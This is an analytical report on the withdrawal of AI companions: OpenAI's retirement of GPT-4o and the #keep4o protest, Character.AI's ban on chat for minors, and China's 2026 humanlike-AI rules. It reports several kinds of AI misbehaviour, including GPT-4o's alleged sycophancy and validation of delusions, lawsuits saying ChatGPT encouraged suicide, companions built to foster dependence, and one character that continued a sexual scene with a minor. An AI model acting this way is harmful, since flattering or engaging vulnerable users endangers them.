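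On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several less popular models from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it did not reverse the decision.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Who lost GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Most users | Everyone who still had it, though some organisations kept limited access until 3 April |
| What OpenAI did next | Restored it within days for paying users | Went ahead with the retirement |
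| Access for developers | Continued | Continued for older versions; the version closest to ChatGPT's ended on 17 February |

### OpenAI's reasons and the 0.1% figure

OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth and conversational style. According to the company, their feedback had since shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had better personalities and let users adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm. It said that most use had moved to GPT-5.2, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring the model would let it concentrate on those most people used. OpenAI acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating, but its announcement did not mention safety or the lawsuits over GPT-4o.

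The 0.1% figure, like the "low single-digit percent" of eligible Replika users who switched back, includes people who never complained. But OpenAI does not say whether it counted all users or only those who could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it, which is close to Replika's figure. People also had to select GPT-4o themselves, and anyone who talked to it once a week would be missing from most days' counts. For every 100 million daily users, 0.1% is 100,000 people, and the figure doesn't measure how badly any of them would take the loss.

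Users who followed OpenAI's suggestion and settled on GPT-5.1 lost that model too on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o was retired, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The same help page explains that old conversations stayed in users' accounts but continued with newer models. Someone who reopened a chat with their companion would find the history intact but a different model replying, which is a form of ambiguous loss.

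Business, enterprise and education customers could still use GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Developers, and in principle any determined user, could keep using it through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. However, Wu points out that on 17 February OpenAI withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version it had matched to the one in ChatGPT. The most recent version left was a fixed copy from November 2024, which was not quite the GPT-4o that people had been talking to in 2025. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring its later improvements to a fixed copy, but it had not done so as of Wu's study in August 2026.

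### What the first protesters wrote

Lai's study covers 6 to 14 August 2025, so it includes only the first removal. Two researchers read and coded all 1,482 posts. They found that 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for practical purposes, and 6% did both. About two thirds did neither, because users who simply demanded the model back gave no reason to code. These are percentages of posts, and the 381 accounts wrote about four each on average, so a few prolific posters could have shifted the figures considerably.

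Users who depended on GPT-4o for practical purposes had often spent months learning its quirks and writing instructions that suited it. One, who used it as a partner in a creative business, called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business." Such users could be worse off even if they felt no grief. Several also thought GPT-5 was worse company. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote. "A lot of smart people are assholes."

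One attached user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This is identity discontinuity, as in the Replika case, but here the user had tied the companion's identity to one particular model. Another user mourned a companion called Hugh and wished for "a chance to say goodbye". The February announcement gave users that chance.

Soulmate's users often tried to rebuild their companions on other apps, but Lai found relatively few such stories under #keep4o. Lai argues that people who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o had nowhere to take it and could only press OpenAI to reverse its decision. That explanation fits posts like the one about Rui. But people who had already moved to another service had little reason to post under a hashtag that asked OpenAI to keep the model, which may partly explain why Lai found so few of their stories there.

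### Whether loss of choice drove the protest

Lai argues that attachment and practical dependence made people unhappy, but that they moved from private complaints to collective protest because OpenAI had taken away their choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Lai draws on reactance theory, which holds that people who feel someone is restricting their freedom are motivated to win it back, and resist more when the restriction is blatant.

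To test this, Lai used word lists to score each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice. A post scored 3 if it used openly coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed". Lai used other lists to find posts about users' rights, consent or a say in decisions, and posts about friendship, grief or betrayal.

| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Used the language of rights | Used the language of relationships |
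|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The striking jump in the last row comes from only 16 of 31 posts, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 34% to 69%. It would be wider still if the same few people wrote several of the posts. Lai calls the pattern suggestive. Posts that described an explicit loss of choice without using coercive words mentioned rights no more often than the rest.

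Lai also concludes that posts about lost choice tend to use the language of rights but not the language of relationships. The evidence for this is less clear. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice, even by implication, were 1.85 times as likely as others to use the language of rights and 1.44 times as likely to use the language of relationships. The margins of error on these ratios overlap a great deal, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

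A larger problem is that every post in the study came from the protest. Comparing protesters with one another can show that those who wrote "forced" also tended to write about rights, as one would expect of angry people making a political argument. To show why they protested when other users did not, Lai would have needed to compare them with users who lost GPT-4o and stayed quiet. Lai describes the results as associations but makes a stronger claim in the abstract, calling the loss of choice a "key catalyst".

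Giving users a choice may still help. In the experiment that asked companion users to imagine an update that turned their companion cold, participants expected to mourn it less if they could restore the old version. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option in August 2025 while keeping GPT-5, which suggests that it also thought a choice would satisfy many of the people complaining.

### Japanese and English reactions

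In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), Naito compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones from 8 and 9 August 2025, nearly all from X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English-speaking users more often joked, insulted the company or criticised how it made decisions. Naito attributes the difference to culture, drawing on a theory that people in East Asia tend to see themselves through their relationships, and people in the West more as independent individuals.

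The gap is too big to be due to chance, but the coding may have widened it. Naito put ambiguous posts in whichever category had the stronger emotional tone, and posts with an ambiguous tone were more common in Japanese. Sarcasm and memes, which are harder to read as attachment, were more common in English. Naito was the only human coder. The second was a version of GPT-5, the model the posters were complaining about, and its labels differed from Naito's on 27 of the 150 posts.

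Even if the gap is real, it may not be cultural. People use X differently in different countries, and the Japanese users who posted in the first 48 hours may have been unusually devoted to GPT-4o. Naito didn't adjust for such differences, and acknowledges that the results apply only to these platforms, search terms and days. Still, the results suggest that companies or researchers who look only at English complaints could misjudge how users elsewhere are reacting to a change.

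### The campaign after August

Wu followed #keep4o for much longer than Lai or Naito, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Posting spiked in August, rose again whenever OpenAI made a related change, and was highest around GPT-4o's retirement in February.

The removal with two weeks' notice drew more protest than the removal with none, but this does not show that notice made things worse. By February, campaigners had had six months to organise, had already won once, and knew that this removal was meant to be permanent. Notice also gives people time to protest before the removal happens, and the number of posts measures protest rather than distress. Still, two weeks' warning was not enough to keep users calm.

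Wu used a language model to sort the posts by the reasons and demands in them. About 40% gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. These percentages add up to more than 100 because a post could count under two headings.

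Users' demands went beyond getting the model back. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% that asked for access. Another 21% objected to changes in how the model behaved while it was still available, such as OpenAI's practice of switching sensitive conversations to another model. Around 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as more notice or a better substitute. Only 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy, which fits what consumer organisations said about players of closed games.

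These percentages are rough. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, sorted the posts. Wu has so far compared its classification of reasons with those of other models and one human reader on 200 posts. Agreement with the human was moderate to good, depending on the category, but Wu has not yet checked the classification of demands. Accounts also averaged about ten posts each, so the most committed campaigners count for much more than people who posted once.

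### No measurements of the people who lost GPT-4o

Lai, Naito and Wu studied posts. None of them measured users' mental health or followed the same people over time, so their studies cannot show how users who said GPT-4o had rescued them from depression were doing a month after losing it.

The studies also had no comparison group, although the removals created possible ones. In August, paying users got GPT-4o back within days, while free users did not. The two groups differ in other ways, but a researcher who had surveyed both beforehand could have compared how each changed. In February, OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, with the same notice. Regular users of GPT-4.1 would have had to change their habits too, but there was no comparable movement to save it. If GPT-4o's users had fared worse than GPT-4.1's, that would suggest they were affected by the loss of a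 bond and not just the nuisance of switching.

### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters complained that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that complaint by sending identical scripts to three OpenAI models. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, in which a user talks about subjects such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts or falling in love with the chatbot. Each model went through each conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies in all. An automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier conversation into account.

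| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy between the models were within the range of chance. The newer models were better at detecting that someone was in danger but more likely to give advice that they should have left to a professional, and both of these differences were statistically significant.

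GPT-4o's scores fell well below its averages at some points in the conversations. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes being in distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In another, a lonely retired person gradually comes to depend on the chatbot. By the eighth reply, GPT-4o scored 4.0 and GPT-5-mini almost 10. GPT-4o did better in the script about panic attacks, averaging 9.7 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 7.6 for GPT-5-mini.

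Keeman and Keeman's conclusion that users misdiagnosed what they had lost goes too far, mainly because they did not test the models that replaced GPT-4o for most of the protesters. Paying users who lost GPT-4o in February moved to full-sized models such as GPT-5.2, not to GPT-5-mini, and OpenAI removed o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o. The researchers also used the API and briefly instructed every model to be warm, which could have evened out the difference that users were complaining about.

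The scoring is another weakness. The automated judge is a product of the first author's company, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. All three models averaged almost 9 out of 10 for empathy, so the judge may not have been able to distinguish a good reply from one that a user would remember for weeks. The scripts were also fixed, so no user could respond to a reply, share a joke or refer to something from the previous month. Users who said that GPT-4o understood them may have meant this kind of exchange rather than what a clinical rubric measures as empathy.

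Keeman and Keeman suggest that people nevertheless preferred GPT-4o because its replies varied more and users remembered the occasional brilliant one. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and users didn't become as devoted to it. The researchers answer that o4-mini was mainly for developers, so few people chatted with it. That may be true, although ChatGPT users could choose it until February 2026. The explanation is still a guess, and the study wasn't designed to test it.

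The results on crises are more useful than the result on empathy. They come from only five runs of each script, so the exact scores mean little, but a model that even occasionally misses a teenager's disclosure of self-harm is dangerous. The results also show how a user could sincerely prefer the model that was worse at protecting them, since someone in a crisis finds it hard to notice that a kind reply has missed the crisis.

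### Sycophancy and the lawsuits

The strongest reason for retiring GPT-4o is its alleged sycophancy, which OpenAI did not mention in its announcement. Critics say the model flattered users and agreed with them when it should have challenged them. OpenAI had withdrawn an update in April 2025 for this reason. Wu notes that the company also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o among GPT-5's safety improvements. On this view, the warmth that users missed and the harm that critics feared had the same source, because a chatbot that always agrees with its users is pleasant to talk to but does little to correct their delusions.

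Families and former users have sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Case Update*, by the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups bringing the suits, says they arise from GPT-4o and allege that it is a defective product. On 30 January 2026, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, a San Francisco judge agreed to handle the first group of cases together. Most reports count 12 cases in that group, although Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. The motion to handle them together discussed eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's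 *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026. Much depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, under which they would have to prove that it was defective but not that OpenAI was careless. They argue that putting emotional intimacy before safety was a design defect. OpenAI argues that this branch of law does not apply because ChatGPT is a service. The coordinated cases have not produced a verdict, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

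Other courts are dealing with similar claims. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a suit over a murder-suicide to proceed, without deciding whether its claims were true (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The suit alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's belief that his mother was spying on him. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general separately sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was manipulating users and building dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

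Like the protest posts, the lawsuits come from people with a grievance and can't show how many users GPT-4o harmed or helped. So many people use ChatGPT that some of them would have died by suicide whatever it told them, and nobody has compared ChatGPT users' suicide rate with that of similar people who don't use it. But the plaintiffs can draw on saved conversations, which are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote. If it encouraged someone to die, that is a serious failure even if a court later finds that it did not cause the death.

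Retiring GPT-4o would reduce these harms only if its successors are safer. Keeman and Keeman's results suggest that newer models are better at recognising a crisis, and OpenAI reports less emotional reliance, though it is assessing its own product. Some of the lawsuits concern events after the retirement. The San Francisco Focal reports that the Lebanese family's 15-year-old son died in April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and that the family blames conversations he had with the chatbot that spring. Claims about the older model have also continued, as people may take months to bring them. In July, Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reported one from a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

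Naito gives another reason to act early. Once many users are attached to a model, they see any later safety change as an attack on a friend, and the company may delay it to avoid a backlash. The events of August 2025 fit this fairly well. OpenAI reversed the removal within days, and GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. If the critics are right about the model, other users' attachment to it left some vulnerable users exposed for longer.

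### The campaigners' reply

This argument relies on a view of the campaigners that they dispute. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a specific demand, 13% objected to people calling GPT-4o's users addicted or deluded, or dismissing their posts as spam. They had some provocation. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon. Many campaigners also say that the model did them good. "ChatGPT 4o saved me from anxiety and depression," wrote one user whom Lai quotes. Such testimony is no better or worse than the plaintiffs' as evidence of what happens to most users, so the two deserve equal weight.

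Their second argument is that users should have more control over which model they use. About a fifth of the posts that made demands asked for such control, including the right to refuse a switch. OpenAI has accepted part of this principle, since its retirement announcement also promised a version of ChatGPT for over-18s based on "treating adults like adults". On the same basis, it might let adults choose an older model after a clear warning. But the adults most at risk, such as someone in a manic episode, may be the least able to judge the warning, and this approach wouldn't protect teenagers who lie about their age.

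The campaigners could add that OpenAI did not treat GPT-4o as too dangerous to use. It kept the model for some business and education customers until April and left older versions available to developers, who could build companion apps on them. The business exception is easy to defend, because a custom GPT used for accounting is much less risky than one a lonely person confides in. Developer access is harder to reconcile with a safety argument, because it lets the same kind of relationship continue in apps where OpenAI has less control over what users see. But OpenAI never made that argument. It said it was retiring a model that few people still used, and by that account the dispute is over how much a company owes those users.

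## Withdrawal from minors: Character.AI and social media bans

Character.AI gave safety as its reason for ending open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, whereas OpenAI did not mention safety when it announced GPT-4o's retirement. Character.AI hosts more than 10 million user-created characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the site. Users can talk to as many characters as they like, so a teenager who lost access might have lost one close companion, several or just a pastime.

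### The death of Sewell Setzer and the pressure that followed

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI. He had fallen in love with one of them, confided in it for days on end and exchanged sexual fantasies with it, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. In October 2024, his family sued the company for wrongful death, alleging that the site's design encouraged emotional dependence and lacked safeguards for vulnerable users. The same day, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Other families sued over the following year.

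In September 2025, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI products for children, argued in testimony to the US Senate that AI companions create dependence by constantly validating users' emotions and asking follow-up questions to keep them talking (Torney, 2025). He argued that these techniques work especially well on teenagers. California passed safety rules for chatbots that autumn. On 28 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to keep minors off AI companions, and Character.AI announced its own ban the next day.

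In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said it was responding to news reports and to regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". When it made changes in 2024, it had treated sexual content as the problem. With the ban, it went further and acknowledged that long conversations with a chatbot might themselves be bad for teenagers.

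### How the company phased out chat

Teenagers had 27 days' notice before the cut-off on 25 November. During that time, Character.AI limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks, according to Fortune (2025). Unlike the families of Moxie's child users, they had a firm date.

Character.AI also offered more help than most providers. It consulted teenagers through the non-profit ConnectSafely, gave users time to download their chat histories and apologised to them in a letter. It partnered with Koko and ThroughLine to help users at risk find support. These details come from Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

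SiliconANGLE estimated that the ban affected about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, or 2 million people. The number may be higher, because teenagers could register with a false age. Character.AI has consistently declined to give journalists data on its users' ages, according to Harrison Dupré in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats*.

To find users under 18, Character.AI used software that estimates age from users' conversations and linked accounts, and an outside firm, Persona, that checks government ID. Many adults objected. One 20-year-old wrote, "no way in hell am I putting my ID into a chatbot site". The online safety organisation Internet Matters says users who want to chat must now take a selfie and may have to provide more evidence. Stricter age checks let fewer minors through but also drive away some adults.

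Under-18s could keep their accounts and review old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. They could also use Stories, a new feature in which users pick two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then make choices that steer the plot, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. The characters were still on the site, but teenagers could no longer talk to them. That resembles ambiguous loss, although the company had explained what was ending and when, whereas Replika's users had to guess.

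### How teenagers, parents and clinicians reacted

Some teenagers were distraught. One wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days," and 13-year-old Olga Lopez told the Wall Street Journal, "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots." Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who consider the ban much needed, report that several users called it "absolute hell".

Others were relieved. One self-described minor quoted by Harrison Dupré had tried and failed to quit, and wrote, "Seriously, this app is a drug, it's a disease." A teenager quoted by Dataconomy (2025) was angry about the ban but happy that "my addiction might be over finally". A third had at one point spent 13 hours a day on the site and blamed it for stunting their learning and social skills. This user also described being severely depressed and wrote that the site "kinda keeps me alive."

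These posts show that the ban upset some teenagers and pleased others, but not how many of each there were. Anyone on Reddit can also claim to be a minor. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) used a language model to search more systematically for posts that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. They analysed 3,930 of these, mostly about what companions meant to their users. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's attributions to teenagers were correct by the researchers' standard, but nobody checked the writers' real ages.

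Some of these users accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing the comfort and creative play they valued more. One could no longer use a companion app to manage their mental health because they were a minor. Their preferred solution, a safer chat for teenagers, depends on filters that have not always worked. When another user said they were underage, the character continued the sexual scene.

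The parents' campaign group ParentsTogether called the announcement an important recognition of serious risks but said it was unclear how the company would enforce the ban. IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots* reports that the ban came too late for one mother whose child had been harmed. *Why Your Teen Shouldn’t Be Using AI Companions*, guidance from the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, advises against teenagers using such products at all.

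Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but feared its effects in the following weeks. She told KQED that children might feel as though their best friend or boyfriend had just died, and that some suicidal behaviour had been associated with abrupt loss. She asked California's public health department to warn parents, but the department did not tell KQED whether it would. Torney preferred the daily limit to a sudden stop but wanted a more gradual reduction, direct links to clinicians, and advice for parents on recognising dependence.

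### What the excluded teenagers did next

No published study appears to have followed the teenagers who lost access. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports anecdotally that young people still get in by giving a false age. It is unknown how many did so, moved to another chatbot or spent more time with friends.

Do and colleagues include the ban in their comparison but do not estimate its effect separately. Across the events they could analyse, they found no reliable sign that distress rose more when a change affected children or other vulnerable groups. This is weak reassurance, because they had few such events to analyse and Character.AI's forums mix adults with minors, which could obscure a strong reaction among the minors.

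The closest experiment is the trial that removed a social robot from some autistic children's homes. If teenagers excluded from Character.AI responded as those children did, they would have lost a source of comfort and gained some practice interacting with people. But the children in the trial were much younger.

### Experiments in giving up Facebook and Instagram

Experiments on giving up social media have involved far more people. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 61% would accept less than $102. The researchers paid a random selection of these people to deactivate and compared them with the rest of that group. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues,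 2025) reported two much larger experiments from before the 2020 US election. The researchers paid some users to stay away for six weeks and others for only the first week.

| Experiment | People randomised | Time away | Improvement in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | About 1,700 | Four weeks | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | Six weeks, compared with one | 0.060 standard deviations |
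| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | Six weeks, compared with one | 0.041 standard deviations |

The 2018 experiment measured wellbeing with a broad index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, while the 2020 experiments used only happiness, depression and anxiety. A gain of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, which few people would notice. The samples are large enough to show that the average effect was positive but small.

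The people who left Facebook in 2018 spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended, which suggests that some had been using it more than they wanted to. In 2020, the gain from leaving Instagram came mainly from women under 25. This is the closest these results come to evidence about teenagers, but the finding was exploratory and all the participants were adults.

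### Early results of Australia's ban

Australia's law, in force since December 2025, requires platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Researchers led by Australia's University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and again three months later. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

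About two thirds of participants had encountered an age check, but often they only had to state their age. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's.

Another study, which Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reported in July, also found that most children had stayed on the platforms. Account ownership fell from 52% to 42%, with statistically significant drops on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. There is no sign yet that the ban drove children to chatbots, but most had little reason to look for a substitute because they were still on social media.

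These results measure use, not wellbeing. They show that the ban was easy to get round in its first months, and say almost nothing about what happens to children who really lose social media. Even a good survey of wellbeing would struggle to find an effect this early. Suppose the ban took accounts from one child in ten, and each of them gained 0.06 standard deviations, as Facebook's adult users did. The average for all children would then rise by only 0.006. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need

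*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.006² ≈ 436,000

children in each group. Following the same children over time would reduce the number, but nowhere near to 408. A finding of no change in Australian teenagers' average mental health would therefore be weak evidence that losing social media makes no difference to them.

### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, people who gave up a social product they used every day felt slightly better on average. This may not apply to Character.AI's teenagers, because the participants were adults who had agreed to leave, were paid for it and knew they could return within weeks. The 2018 experiment also excluded anyone who wanted $102 or more to leave, which probably removed many of the people who would have missed Facebook most. The remaining participants were very different from a teenager who writes that a chatbot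 keeps them alive.

Average outcomes can also improve while a few people are seriously harmed. If 99% of users gained 0.07 standard deviations and 1% got worse by one standard deviation, the average would still be a gain of about 0.06. Halpern's warning was about harm to such a minority, which a small average benefit doesn't rule out.

Users also lose different things. Someone who leaves Instagram can still text their friends or see them at school, but a teenager barred from Character.AI has no other way to reach its characters. The teenager could try to recreate a character on another app, as many Soulmate users did, but would get a similar product from a company that might protect them less.

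This difference can also make losing a chatbot less harmful. A teenager who is the only one in class without Instagram may miss invitations and jokes, while one who loses a chatbot loses no contact with people. Teenagers whose chatbot use had replaced time with others might gain more from losing it than Facebook's users did. Some of the users Namvarpour and colleagues studied described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Others said that practising with a chatbot had helped them socially, and one had gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. The deactivation experiments can't show which group is larger.

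### What distress at removal shows

People who want companies to remove chatbots more carefully point to the distress that removal causes, including in Setzer's case. He became despondent when his mother took away his phone as a punishment, and after his death she interpreted this as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. This is only one case, and he had already spent months talking to chatbots, so we can't separate the effect of losing them from the effect of using them. But it is a good reason to watch a heavily attached child closely when access ends.

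Others see the same distress as evidence that the ban was right, because it shows that the product had made teenagers dependent. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, said that difficulty logging off did not mean something was wrong with the teenager. "It means the tech worked exactly as designed," she told the Wall Street Journal. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company had seen teenagers using chatbots for hours at a time, and that the ban "wasn't a very hard decision".

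Distress at the removal is poor evidence of dependence, though, because teenagers would also be upset to lose something that was doing them good. A child who moves house may cry for days over leaving a best friend, but that doesn't mean the friendship was harmful. Lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and failed attempts to quit before the removal are better evidence of dependence, and some teenagers reported them. It would also help to know how the teenagers were a few months later, but researchers don't have those measurements.

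The two positions can also be combined. Halpern welcomed the ban but still wanted parents to be warned. Torney told the Senate that companions create dependence, then criticised Character.AI for "pulling the plug" without supporting the users it had made dependent. If the distress does come from dependence, the company bears more responsibility for it, because its product caused the dependence.

A slower phase-out gives teenagers time to adjust but keeps them longer on a product the company has decided is unsuitable for them. No experiment has compared fast and slow phase-outs of a chatbot, so Torney's view that slower would be safer is plausible but untested. The right speed probably depends on the danger. There is little reason to phase out sexual conversations with children gradually, but more reason to reduce a heavy user's hours in steps.

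Character.AI reduced minors' chat time before the cut-off, but it started everyone at the same limit of two hours a day. That would have changed little for a teenager who chatted for half an hour after school, but for someone who chatted for 13 hours a day, it meant losing 11 hours at once, weeks before the official end. The company could measure how long each account spent chatting, so it could have set each user's first limit closer to their usual hours and offered help to the heaviest users first.

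## China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI and the loss of Doubao and Qwen companions

Character.AI barred only under-18s from open-ended chat. In July 2026, as China's national rules on humanlike AI came into force, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew companions from adults too on Doubao and Qwen, two of the country's most popular chatbots. The rules allow adults to have AI boyfriends, and the companies themselves made several of the decisions that upset users most, although Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) said in its headline that Beijing had deleted people's AI boyfriends overnight.

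Doubao and Qwen are general assistants, like ChatGPT. Both also let users create custom characters, called "agents". A Doubao user could set an agent's identity, tone and way of speaking, and each agent kept its own memory of past conversations, according to IT Home's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线* (2026). People made tutors, assistants, romantic partners, characters from games, and copies of relatives who had died.

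### What the rules cover and forbid

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and four other government departments issued the rules on 10 April 2026, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. They had consulted on a draft from 27 December to 25 January, according to Digital Policy Alert. The rules, known as the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 July.

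*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the Measures. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style and provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction. The Measures would therefore cover an AI husband in Doubao but not Doubao's help with a spreadsheet.

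Providers may not encourage self-harm or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions. They also may not pander to users so much that they cause emotional dependence and damage users' real relationships, or make replacing social contact an aim of the service. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the rules target emotional dependence itself, not only harmful chatbot statements. American regulators have identified the same risk but acted on it differently.

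The rules are strictest for minors. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other humanlike service. Providers must identify which users are minors and switch them to a special mode that lets guardians limit spending and block particular characters.

For adults, the Measures mostly require providers to give warnings and let users leave. Providers must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, repeat this prominently if the user shows signs of dependence, and remind anyone who has used the service for two hours without a break to watch the time. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop and may not prolong the conversation. If a user appears suicidal, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The Measures do not bar adults from having an AI partner, and they encourage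 providers to develop companionship for older people.

### What a provider must do before closing a service

Article 20 requires providers to tell users before stopping a humanlike service. A provider that can't do so must promptly publish an announcement. The article sets no minimum notice period, so a day's notice would apparently be enough. The Measures don't require a refund, a farewell or a replacement.

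Article 10 of the rules makes providers responsible for safety throughout a service's life, including its termination, but does not say what safety at that stage involves. Article 22 requires a safety assessment when a provider launches a humanlike service or adds functions to one. It does not list closure among the events that require an assessment. Regulators saw emotional dependence as dangerous enough to legislate against, but they required companies to do very little for users who were already dependent.

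Article 16 of the Measures gives users a right to copy their chat logs. The Next Web wrote in August that the Measures gave people no right to take their data with them, which is wrong about those logs. But Article 16 doesn't require a format that another app can read, and The Next Web quotes a complaint on the social network Weibo that there was no easy way to export the histories.

### What the companies chose to do

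Tencent moved first, removing a similar feature from its assistant Yuanbao in June, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*. ByteDance and Alibaba told users about their own shutdowns in early July. Stanciuc says Qwen was to switch off humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and everything else by 15 July, but most other reports mention only the later date.

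| | Qwen | Doubao |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 3 or 4 July | 3 July |
| Characters stopped replying | 10 or 15 July | 15 July |
| Notice | 6 to 12 days | 12 days |
| Old conversations | Inaccessible once the feature closed | Available to read and save until 15 October |
| Replacement | None mentioned | New characters in a sister app, Maoxiang |

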